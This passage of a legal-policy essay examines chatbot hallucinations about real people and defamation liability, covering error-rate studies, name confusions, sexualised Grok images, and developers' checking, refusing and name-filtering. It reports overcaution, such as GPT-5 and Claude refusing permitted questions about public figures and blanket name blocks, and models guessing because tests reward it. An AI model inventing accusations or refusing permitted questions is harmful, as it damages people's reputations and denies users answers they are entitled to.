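The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many the model has never seen, a method that comes from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in a large collection of text appear only once, about a fifth of those mentioned in a fresh sample will probably be new, so Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), contains a simpler version of the argument. It also notes that there is no statistical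 reason for a model to invent the titles of published articles, because few of them are missing from the training text. But if half of some type of everyday fact appears only once, a model may be wrong about half the time.

Little-known people seem to face more errors. A senator's birthday, committee posts and court cases appear on thousands of pages, while a bookkeeper's may appear once in a club newsletter or nowhere. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI with a long publication record, falls between the two in how much is written about him. He asked a leading open model for his own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also failed to give the right title or year for his doctoral dissertation.

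The argument has two limits that matter for liability. It counts every error, including those that don't damage anyone's reputation, such as a wrong birthday. It also concerns base models that attempt an answer, so a model that replies "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar person isn't subject to the minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses scores better.

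Lidsky and Daves treat hallucinations as inevitable when they propose protecting developers. That is at best partly true of answers about a stranger's criminal record. A model trained on ordinary text will have gaps in its knowledge, but its developer can train it not to fill them with guesses. The bookkeeper's lawyer could use that to argue negligence.

### How models recognise a name

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They found that the model declined questions about a person by default, and that other parts of the network suppressed this default when the name was familiar. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they switched on the parts that respond to familiar names, it answered that Batkin plays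 chess.

If other models work in the same way, the people most at risk may be those who are better known than the invented bookkeeper but less known than the invented senator. A model may decline to answer about the bookkeeper and have plenty of accurate material on the senator. But it may have seen the name of someone who led a stadium campaign often enough to treat it as familiar, without having learned much else about her. American law may also require her to prove actual malice.

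Fame seems to affect the kind of errors models make as well as the number. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports tests on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with subjects grouped by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. For the least-viewed group, 5% of the answers were correct, 94% were hallucinations unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject, and 1% were hallucinations built from real associations. For the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 34% and 14%.

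Errors built from real associations are harder to catch, because the model's internal activity looks much as it does during correct recall. Google's apparent confusion of James Keene with the prisoner he informed on is probably an error of this kind. A developer might block most inventions about the bookkeeper by detecting that the model lacks relevant information, but the same check would miss more of the errors about Keene.

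### What the tests measure

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, used to include PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose details are public. Techzine gives GPT-4.5's hallucination rate on it as 19%. OpenAI reported higher rates for two reasoning models from April 2025, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more incorrect ones.

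The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) replaced PersonQA with other tests, including FActScore, in which a model writes biographies of notable people and a grading model with web access checks each claim. The card reports that without web search, 3.7% of the claims in biographies by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, against 24.2% for o3. With web search, the rates fell to about a quarter of those levels, 1.0% and 5.7%.

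These rates are per claim, and a biography contains many claims. If a biography had 30 claims and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about one in four at a 1.0% error rate and about two in three at 3.7%, though most of those mistakes would be harmless.

OpenAI has since changed the test again. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only past conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The section has no separate result for questions about people. Because the test includes only errors that users flagged, it also leaves out any falsehood that its reader believed, such as the one that led the builder to turn the bookkeeper down.

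None of these tests measures the bookkeeper's risk. PersonQA and FActScore cover people with enough public information for a grader to check the answers, so they test what chatbots say about people like the senator.

### Whether obscure subjects get worse answers

Studies that compare famous and obscure subjects mostly find more errors about the obscure ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), 74% to 88% of what GPT-5 wrote about well-known subjects was accurate, depending on the domain, compared with 50% to 63% for little-known ones. The subjects do not appear to be people, so the result is indirect evidence about private individuals.

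*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports more mixed results. It sorted 600 subjects into three groups by how many facts Wikidata, a public database, holds about them. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, rose from 37% for the least documented group to 48% for the best documented. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69% to 62%, while the share of known facts it produced rose from 34% to 47%. GPT-5.4 probably makes more claims about familiar subjects and gets more wrong as a result. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did about equally badly with all three groups.

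If newer models increasingly behave like GPT-5.4, the assumption that private individuals face a higher error rate may weaken. But even the least documented subjects in that study have a Wikidata entry, and most private individuals don't.

Models also don't simply attribute everything to whoever is more famous. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions that required a choice between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those the models got wrong, depending on the model and its settings. The models were therefore less likely to err when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, perhaps because they had learned enough about him to rule him out.

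*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on an ordinary person. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering professor in Stockholm, asked 29 models for his biography and marked the answers himself. He isn't widely known, and he has never found anyone else with his name. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview made four, and xAI's Grok 4 made at least nine. One model answered that there was no widely recognised figure by that name, which he accepted as correct.

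The wrong answers gave him false birth dates, universities, research groups and prizes. None of the errors he lists accused him of a crime, and some were flattering, such as a European research grant he never won. So a model can be badly wrong about an obscure person without defaming him. But he asked only for a biography. Someone who asks "What was he convicted of?" has already suggested a crime, and a model that tends to accept the suggestion could do much more damage.

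### Two people with the same name

Some of the worst false accusations against a person are true of someone else. Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often cluster together people who rarely appear in training data, which makes it harder to reproduce details specific to one of them. A common surname adds to the problem. Even a system that searches the web can find an accurate article about the wrong person.

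Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and aerospace educator who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Microsoft's Bing combined the two men in a single paragraph, using the spelling "Jeffrey" for the educator. Quinn Emanuel reproduces the text, which begins with the professor's nickname, continues with "However, Battle was sentenced", and then describes eighteen years in prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

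Every part of that paragraph was true of one of the two men. Volokh thinks that someone using an ordinary search engine might have seen stories about both Battles and realised that they were different people, but the summary removed that clue. The educator sued for money and, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, for permanent removal of the false information, but the court sent the case to private arbitration.

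An AI model can confuse an obscure person with a notorious criminal who has the same name. An equally obscure person with an unusual name is fairly safe from this error. Under American law, courts consider how well known the plaintiff is, but that doesn't indicate how well known the plaintiff's namesake is.

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia, is well known in Canada, but his fame didn't protect him from harm. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled his concert and confronted him with a Google AI Overview that identified him as a sex offender, which was how he learned of the claim. In The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation* (2026), he traces the claims to online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

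MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for 1.5 million Canadian dollars. According to 105.9 The Region (2026), the overview described him as being on the national sex offender registry and having convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet, and assault causing bodily harm. He ended the suit by filing a notice on July 29, 2026, so no Canadian court will decide whether Google was responsible in his case.

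His experience has features of both invented plaintiffs' cases. He lost a booking because one reader believed a false output, much as the bookkeeper lost a job because the builder believed one. But the First Nation told him why it had cancelled and later apologised publicly, and newspapers across Canada covered the mistake. A private individual who lost work the same way probably would not get an explanation.

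### Who believes it and what it costs

Riehl doubted the accusation against Walters and soon found that it was false. The First Nation believed the accusation against MacIsaac. Customers of Wolf River Electric believed the one against the company and, according to PPC Land, cancelled contracts worth $388,000. These cases can't show how often people believe false outputs, because an output that nobody believes rarely leads to a lawsuit.

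There are good reasons to expect readers to believe false claims more often when the subject is obscure. A student who reads that a sitting senator was convicted of fraud may wonder why he has never heard of it, and can check within seconds. A builder who reads the same about a bookkeeper may have no earlier impression of the bookkeeper, and finding nothing in the news wouldn't reassure him much, because newspapers seldom cover small fraud cases. Politics could have the opposite effect, since someone who dislikes the senator may be more willing to believe the claim.

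The loss that each believer causes probably differs even more. The builder alone decides whether the bookkeeper gets the next job, while a voter who believes the lie about the senator controls one vote and may never have intended to give it to him. But a politician's losses aren't proportional to the number of believers. A hundred lost votes can decide a very close election, though they don't affect the result of most, and losing one donor can matter more than losing a thousand voters. Voters who believe a lie about a candidate are also harmed themselves, and the senator's damages don't measure that harm.

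### Who appears in fake sexual images

Researchers can compare public figures and private individuals more directly in the case of sexual images, because they can look at who is in them. This comparison also doesn't need one of the four quantities, viewers' belief, because a fake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

At the turn of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to CTV News' *Musk's Grok created 3 million sexualized images,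 research says*, the group identified Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, among the people shown. It didn't say how many of the images were made without consent.

The best estimate of the share of images showing public figures comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1 and used a Google model to classify them. Public figures appeared in 6%, and about a third of those were politicians. People in underwear, bikinis or similarly revealing clothing appeared in 53%.

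The 6% is a share of all the images, not only the sexualised ones. But even if every picture of a public figure had shown them in minimal clothing, public figures would account for only about 11% of such pictures. The real share is probably lower, because the six people who appeared most often were all men, including Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Lionel Messi, while 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women. The classifier may have missed some lesser-known influencers, whom an American court might treat as public figures.

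Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found a more even split on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a section where users ask others to make sexual fakes. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of them, and in 60.3% of the videos alone. Requests for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities by almost three to one.

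Earlier studies had put the non-celebrity share at only 4.7%. Cui and colleagues interpret the difference as a shift towards people in users' own social circles, now that anyone can make a fake from a single photograph. That is surely part of the reason, but one of the main sites in the earlier research accepted only celebrities as targets, so some of the difference comes from studying different sites. Cui and colleagues' method of identifying celebrities was also imperfect. It matched human labels for 88 of 100 test images and counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity.

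Celebrities still bear more harm per person, since they are a tiny part of the population but appeared in 44% of the 4chan material. Private individuals make up most of the victims because there are so many of them, though each faces a much smaller risk. The federal law on such images protects adults whether or not they are famous, whereas defamation law favors private individuals by giving them an easier claim.

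### An example with invented numbers

The same pattern can arise with text. The numbers below are invented, and a "unit" is a fixed amount of loss, so one unit is as bad for the senator as it is for the bookkeeper.

| | One senator | One bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in a year | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Answers with a damaging falsehood | 0.1%, or 1,000 | 2%, or 1 |
| Readers who believe it | 10%, or 100 | Half, or 0.5 on average |
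| Loss per believer | 1 unit | 40 units |
| Expected harm to each person | 100 units | 20 units |
| People in this position | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total harm | 100 units | 200,000 units |

The senator's expected loss is five times that of any one bookkeeper, but the 10,000 bookkeepers' combined expected loss is 2,000 times his. Their total is higher, even though together they attract only half as many queries as he does, because a false answer about a bookkeeper does 20 units of harm on average, compared with 0.1 for one about the senator.

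Web search could greatly reduce this harm. It cut GPT-5's errors about notable people to about a quarter of their previous level, and if it did the same for bookkeepers, their total harm would fall to roughly 50,000 units. Search would presumably reduce the senator's harm by a similar proportion, so the ratio between them would stay the same. That ratio would shrink only if search reduced errors about little-known people by a larger proportion. The next table holds the senator's harm at 100 units and changes only the error rate for bookkeepers.

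| Effect of web search on answers about bookkeepers | False answers | Harm to each | Harm to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20 | 200,000 |
| Cuts errors to a quarter | 0.5% | 5 | 50,000 |
| Makes answers as reliable as those about the senator | 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Doubles errors by finding people with the same name | 4% | 40 | 400,000 |
| Makes the two totals equal | 0.001% | 0.01 | 100 |

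Private losses would still be a hundred times larger even if search made chatbots as accurate about bookkeepers as about senators. The totals would be equal only if the system made one damaging error in every 100,000 answers about bookkeepers. Search may not lower the error rate that far, because there is often nothing accurate to find about a private individual. The answers about Battle and MacIsaac both came from search products, and both attributed someone else's crimes to them.

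The size of each group matters as much as any error rate. If nobody asked about nine bookkeepers in ten, the private total would fall to 20,000 units, still 200 times the senator's. However, the table leaves out what readers do with false answers. A user who posted the false claim that the senator had been convicted during a campaign, and persuaded 200,000 voters, would cause as much harm as all the false answers about bookkeepers combined. The user might bear much of the responsibility for that harm, but the harm began with the developer's system.

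The system cards, studies and lawsuits described here supply few of the real values. They give error rates for notable people and for subjects with Wikipedia or Wikidata entries, but not the number of queries an ordinary person attracts, the share of errors about people that would damage a reputation, the share of readers who believe a false accusation, or the average loss when readers believe one. None of them tests chatbots on a broad sample of people with no public profile.

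Developers could easily count the queries that name private individuals in their own records. They could also extend Monperrus's method by recruiting a thousand volunteers, asking a chatbot whether each has a criminal record, and having the volunteers mark the answers. It would be harder to measure how many readers believe false answers and what losses follow, because someone would have to follow up with the people who asked. The bookkeepers in the example couldn't supply that information, because most of those who lose work over a false answer would never learn the reason.

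## What each rule would lead developers to do

The remaining reason for the actual malice rule is that public debate needs room for error, but Volokh sees a problem for AI developers that newspapers don't have. A reporter knows whether she is writing about a senator or a bookkeeper, so she can save her most careful checking for the bookkeeper. In a Volokh Conspiracy post on the aggregate costs of liability, Volokh doubts that an AI system can reliably make that distinction. A developer that fears negligence claims from private individuals might therefore make its system cautious about everybody. Voters would then get vaguer answers about officials, even though the law would let the developer say more.

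### Telling a senator from a bookkeeper

Volokh's doubt seems too strong for the most prominent people. A developer can give its system a list of the 100 US senators, for example. Less prominent people are harder to sort, partly because their status under American law can depend on the subject. The bookkeeper who campaigns against a stadium may be a public figure in an answer about the stadium and a private individual in an answer about something else. A name alone may also not identify the person, as when Bing attributed another man's prison sentence to Jeffery Battle. A judge decides these questions long after the answer, having heard lawyers for each side, but the system has only a few seconds to decide them.

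Researchers have studied similar problems but have not tested this one. The 4chan study sorted influencers by follower count, whereas courts look at what a person did in a controversy. *ReLearn* (2025), a method for making a language model forget chosen information, sorts facts instead of people. It has a model judge whether a sentence about a public figure reveals something private. Names, occupations, birth dates and awards count as public, while parents' names, email addresses and home addresses count as private. This is much easier than what the law requires, because someone has already decided that the person is a public figure.

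Nobody seems to have published a test of how often a chatbot would agree with judges about who is a public figure, though researchers could build one from decided libel cases. A developer can still act on the probability that someone is a public figure, as it does when it filters spam.

### Checking, guessing and refusing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an answer about a person costs the developer 2 cents and removes any damaging falsehood, and that an unchecked answer does its subject an average of 10 cents of harm. Under the two-standard rule, a developer that has received no complaints pays for that harm only if it skipped the check and the subject is a private individual.

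A developer that could identify private individuals perfectly would check only the answers about them. One that can't tell who is private has to treat everyone alike. Checking every answer costs 2 cents per answer. Checking none costs 10 cents for each answer about a private individual, so the two choices cost the same when 20% of answers concern private individuals. Above that share, the developer checks everyone, and the senator benefits from care that the law requires only for the bookkeeper. Below it, the developer checks no one and pays the private claims. For example, if 10,000 bookkeepers attract 50 queries each and one senator attracts a million, a third of the queries concern private individuals, so the developer checks everyone.

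Real systems would sort public figures from private individuals imperfectly, so the 20% threshold would apply to each answer separately. If a system estimates a 1% chance that a sitting senator is a private individual, skipping the check costs the developer a tenth of a cent, so the developer skips it. If the estimate for the stadium campaigner is 40%, skipping costs 4 cents, so the developer runs the check. People whose status is uncertain would therefore get extra care, which doesn't look like much of a loss to public debate.

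So far no answer has become vaguer, because checking only makes answers more accurate. Volokh's worry depends on a third choice, refusing to answer. Suppose a refusal costs the developer 1 cent because it slightly annoys the user, while the user loses information worth more than that. The developer now has no reason to check anything, since refusing is cheaper. It refuses whenever the chance that the subject is private exceeds 10%. If it can't tell public figures from private individuals, and more than 10% of answers concern private individuals, it refuses all questions about people, including senators.

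The table shows the combined losses to the developer, users and subjects from 100 answers, 70 about public figures and 30 about private individuals. With perfect sorting and no refusals, for instance, the developer spends 60 cents on checks and the 70 unchecked answers cause $7 of harm. In the last two columns, each refused answer about a private individual costs users 5 cents.

| Rule for a first false answer | Developer can only check or not check | Developer can refuse; a lost answer about a public figure costs users 5 cents | Developer can refuse; a lost answer about a public figure costs users 15 cents |
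|---|---|---|---|
| Two standards, perfect sorting | $7.60 | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| Two standards, no sorting | $2.00 | $6.00 | $13.00 |
| Negligence for everyone | $2.00 | $6.00 | $13.00 |
| No liability before a complaint | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The second and third rows are identical because a developer that can't tell public figures from private individuals behaves the same under two standards as it would under a single negligence standard. In this example, the legal distinction still decides who wins in court but doesn't affect how carefully the system treats anyone.

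The last column is the best case for keeping two standards. If answers about public figures are very valuable to the public and refusing costs developers little, the two-standard rule with good sorting beats both alternatives. If refusing isn't possible, or if the lost answers are worth only 5 cents, it does worse than applying negligence to everyone, because it leaves 70 people exposed to harm that 2 cents would have prevented. So the argument from public debate depends largely on whether developers would refuse or check.

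Competition and cheaper checks would both push developers towards checking answers instead of refusing to give them. If users leave a chatbot that won't discuss senators, a refusal might cost the developer 3 cents instead of 1, and it would check every answer at a total cost of $2. Checks could be cheaper because most of the damage comes from accusations. Volokh suggested on The Volokh Conspiracy rechecking only the answers that appear to allege misconduct. If one answer in 50 does, the average cost of checking falls from 2 cents to 0.04 cents, plus the cost of spotting the accusations. Refusing would then cost more than checking, and a developer would save almost nothing by leaving senators out of the checks.

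The harm a falsehood does also depends on how much readers trust it. In *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (2019), Daniel Hemel and Ariel Porat argue that liability can help honest speakers, because people trust a statement more when lying is expensive. In *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (2019), Yonathan Arbel and Murat Mungan argue that if strict law makes readers less sceptical, each falsehood that gets through does more damage. For chatbots, the 10 cents of harm therefore isn't fixed. It would probably rise as the checks improved, since a builder who has never caught the chatbot in a mistake has less reason to doubt what it tells him about the bookkeeper.

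### Names that ended the conversation

The best-known case of a developer stopping its model from discussing particular people is ChatGPT's block on the names of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* also lists Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

A crude filter with the names written into it stopped the reply before it reached the user, according to an Ars Technica report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat ended if the phrase "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the user's prompt. TechSpot found that typing a name backwards and asking the chatbot to reverse it didn't get around the filter. The filter covered only OpenAI's own consumer apps. The software developer Simon Willison, who collected the reports on his blog, noted that it didn't affect the API,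 the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models (Willison, 2024).

Complaints explained the list better than fame did. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. But Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, had never complained and didn't know why he was on the list. The block on David Mayer's name may have been a mistake that arose from an earlier one. According to Techdirt, the name most likely referred to a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant, and many other people share it. OpenAI lifted that block within days of the publicity.

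Techdirt calls such blocks perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but says they are neither sustainable nor scalable. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, replied under the article that the filter dated from April 2023 and existed to stop ChatGPT from making up information about people. Both accounts fit the third choice in the example, since OpenAI lost very little by blocking questions about six people.

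Meta made a similar choice with Robby Starbuck, who found its chatbot's false claims about him in August 2024. According to his complaint, as described in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025), Meta let the chatbot keep repeating them for months after he reported them, then removed his name from its written answers altogether. He said this "blacklisting" didn't solve the problem, because Meta still included his name in news stories, and users could ask for more about him from there. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and conceded that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Grimmelmann told Parvini that such falsehoods are difficult to prevent, and that companies often say they would have to cripple or close a product if courts held them liable for every bad output.

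After Senator Marsha Blackburn complained, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio rather than just filtering names, so people who used it there for poetry or code also lost access.

All of these complaints came from people whom an American court would probably treat as public figures or officials, so their legal claims were weaker than a private individual's would be. The actual malice rule didn't stop the companies from overreacting to them. That counts against the idea that the rule keeps developers willing to answer questions about public figures, at least once someone has complained. It is weaker evidence about answers given before any complaint, where the rule gives developers most of their protection.

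Europe offers some evidence on whether developers would make chatbots avoid discussing politicians if politicians could sue more easily. The leading chatbots operate in England and Germany, where politicians can sue without proving actual malice, and they still discuss politicians there. The legal pressure has been mild so far, since the German orders against Google and xAI awarded no damages. A researcher could ask one chatbot the same questions about British ministers and American senators and compare how often it refuses. Without that comparison, the size of the chilling effect on AI answers is a guess.

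### How often chatbots refuse, and why

Chatbots sometimes refuse questions about people whom the law would let them discuss freely. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on a system that helps AI agents search the web, tested GPT-5 on questions such as who appears in a photograph or where a researcher works. GPT-5 declined even when the answer was a widely indexed fact about a public figure. The grader counted refusals as wrong, so GPT-5 scored below Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, on some of the tests.

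Models can also treat equally famous people differently when deciding whether to refuse. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 American election. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, early Anthropic model, refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The study suggests that caution about election misinformation caused such refusals, and that something about the candidate or the wording affected when models refused. Fear of libel suits was probably not a cause.

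Some refusals are good judgment. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers asked models who had written a text. In one run on 500 published peer reviews, Claude refused in 205 cases, most often because of the harm of naming the wrong person. It named somebody in 64 cases and was wrong in 17 of them, so many of the refusals were justified.

None of these studies covered the builder's question of whether a named person has a criminal record. For an unknown bookkeeper, the right answer is that the system has found nothing, and public debate seems unlikely to suffer if every chatbot gives that answer.

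### What developers' own rules say

Developers publish some of their rules for how their systems should handle information about real people. In places, these rules already treat public figures and private individuals differently, though they don't draw the distinction where the law does. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, says they must not give out private or sensitive information about anybody, even if it is somewhere online. For public figures, they should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. A chatbot should therefore give a user the phone number of a mayor's office but not her personal mobile number.

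The document also treats excessive caution as a mistake. A model breaks the rules if it refuses to give the mayor's office number, or to list estate agents in a Texas town because they are private individuals. Under the document, models should cite sources to validate personal data where possible, which is a small version of the check in the example. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the new one putting more weight on not exposing private personal information.

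A privacy rule of this kind covers true information, so it protects the bookkeeper from a user who wants her home address but does little to protect her from an invented conviction.

Anthropic has instead given public figures more protection than private individuals against invented content. Its *System Prompts* publishes the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation, including one to avoid creative writing that involves real, named public figures and persuasive writing that attributes invented quotations to them. Anthropic revises these instructions with each model, so the wording may not apply to its newest ones. The instruction makes practical sense because users rarely ask for fiction about private individuals, but a developer that relied on the actual malice rule for protection would have little reason to write it.

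Developers' rules on images mostly treat public figures and private individuals alike. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars non-consensual intimate images of anyone. xAI's acceptable-use policy barred pornographic depictions of real people well before Grok began generating images of strangers undressed at the turn of 2026, so published rules are limited evidence of what a developer's model will do. OpenAI did make one distinction when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. It allowed images of adult public figures unless they opted out, which puts the burden of objecting on them.

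Copyright provides the clearest sign of how developers write rules under legal threat. In September 2026, Anthropic added a long instruction against reproducing song lyrics to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubts the timing was a coincidence, because two music publishers had sued the company days before. The instruction covers lyrics that users paste in and describe as their own. It allows works first published before 1929, but tells Claude to decline when it is unsure of the date.

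Claude faces the same sorting problem with song lyrics. It can't always tell old songs from protected ones, and when in doubt it refuses, because a refusal costs Anthropic little and a mistake might cost it a lot. Volokh's prediction about officials follows the same logic. The comparison isn't perfect, because checking an accusation against a source removes most of the danger, while a copied lyric is unlawful even when it is accurate.

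### Stopping one falsehood

Most proposals expect a developer to act once it has notice, so it matters what the developer can do. The options differ in how much true speech they remove along with false speech.

| Method | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Every answer containing the name, in the products where the developer installs it | Silences true answers too, and everyone else with the name |
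| Filter for a name next to a particular accusation | Repeats of the claim in similar words | Misses some rewordings and new accusations |
| Retraining | The model's tendency to produce the claim | Doesn't reach copies that others have downloaded, and can make answers vague |
| Checking accusations against sources | Inventions about anybody, including people who never complained | Costs something on every accusation, and can still accept a page about a namesake |

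The vagueness in the third row can be deliberate. *ReLearn* teaches a model to forget by training it on replacement answers. Under its instructions, these answers should sound professional and stay on topic but leave out names, dates and places. That is tolerable for a private individual's email address, but applied to a senator's record it would produce the vague answers that Volokh fears.

A system can also revise a draft before anyone sees it. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) studies such self-correction for sensitive statements. Its grading instructions include a question with a false premise about the comedian Bill Cosby, and an answer that points out the misunderstanding counts as harmless. A user who asks what the bookkeeper was convicted of needs the same kind of correction, which removes no true speech.

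Only the source check works before anyone complains, so a rule that makes developers liable only after notice gives them little legal reason to build it, though they might still do so to keep users' trust. Under such a rule, developers would be tempted to use the name filter, because it is quick and nearly rules out a repeat of the claim wherever they install it.

### False complaints

A notice rule also encourages people to complain about true statements. A senator who really was convicted of fraud could write to the developer and call the conviction a hallucination. American judges have worried about this since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that a service liable only for what it leaves up will tend to remove whatever anyone complains about. Purnell, in his James Madison Institute article, asks how a company would verify a complainant's identity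 and confirm that the model made up the disputed statement. He doesn't answer either question, or say whether a correction would be enough or the company would have to change the model itself.

A developer's response to a doubtful complaint would depend on how much money it would lose by blocking the person's name. Suppose that investigating a complaint costs $30 and that each refused query costs the developer 1 cent, as before. Blocking the bookkeeper's name would lose 50 queries a year, or 50 cents, so the developer would block it without investigating. Blocking the senator's name would lose a million queries, or $10,000, so the developer would check the court record and reject his false complaint. A bookkeeper who did steal from her last employer could therefore get her record removed from every answer by sending one email.

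Perhaps that is acceptable, since a builder can still search the court's own records. But the same calculation leads developers to block an honest bookkeeper's name entirely, including the name of her business, while they carefully correct claims about the senator. A law could narrow the difference by requiring developers to block the specific claim instead of her whole name. It could also penalise dishonest complaints, as American copyright law does by allowing damages against people who knowingly make false claims of infringement.

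Purnell also worries about baiting, in which someone coaxes a chatbot into libeling them in order to sue. His condition that the user must not have solicited the falsehood would exclude the crudest cases. Requiring proof that somebody else read and believed the answer would exclude more, and most American plaintiffs already have to show something similar.

### Insurance and smaller companies

A developer has to pay for its legal defence under any standard of fault. Volokh expects the early suits over invented quotations and ignored complaints to encourage weaker ones, which would be expensive to defend even if the company won. OpenAI, which had raised more than $10 billion when he wrote in 2023, could afford this more easily than a new rival.

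A small company's difficulty is mainly that its legal costs depend on luck. Suppose one answer in 100 million leads to a lawsuit and each suit costs $500,000. A company that gives a billion answers a year about people can expect about ten suits and budget $5 million for them. A company that gives 10 million answers has about a one in ten chance of a suit that might bankrupt it. Both companies' costs average half a cent per answer, but the small one needs insurance to make its costs predictable.

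Insurers are becoming wary of AI risks. Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions, clauses that take AI risks out of a policy, a week before it published *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional generative-AI exclusions that apply to the part of a business policy that normally covers libel. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, and specialist cover may develop where they do, but a start-up can't assume that an ordinary policy will pay.

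The actual malice rule gives smaller companies only modest relief. It protects them from liability to public figures in most cases, but they may still have to pay for discovery, as Google has in Starbuck's lawsuit. Requiring notice before any lawsuit would save them more, since a company could end many disputes with a correction. Purnell notes that what is reasonable for a small research laboratory may be impossible for a service that answers hundreds of millions of queries a day, so size can also be a disadvantage.

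Volokh answers his own worry by arguing that makers of other new products raise the same objection and courts usually let the claims go ahead. Nobody exempts driverless cars to encourage innovation. A defender of AI companies can answer that a crash is worse than a damaged reputation.

Many smaller companies also build on a larger developer's model through its API instead of training their own, and OpenAI's filter never covered the API. Hood could therefore have sued a start-up whose hiring assistant repeated the false accusation against him, even though OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Large developers could pass complaints and corrections on to their business customers at little cost, and this would help small companies more than most changes to the standard of fault.
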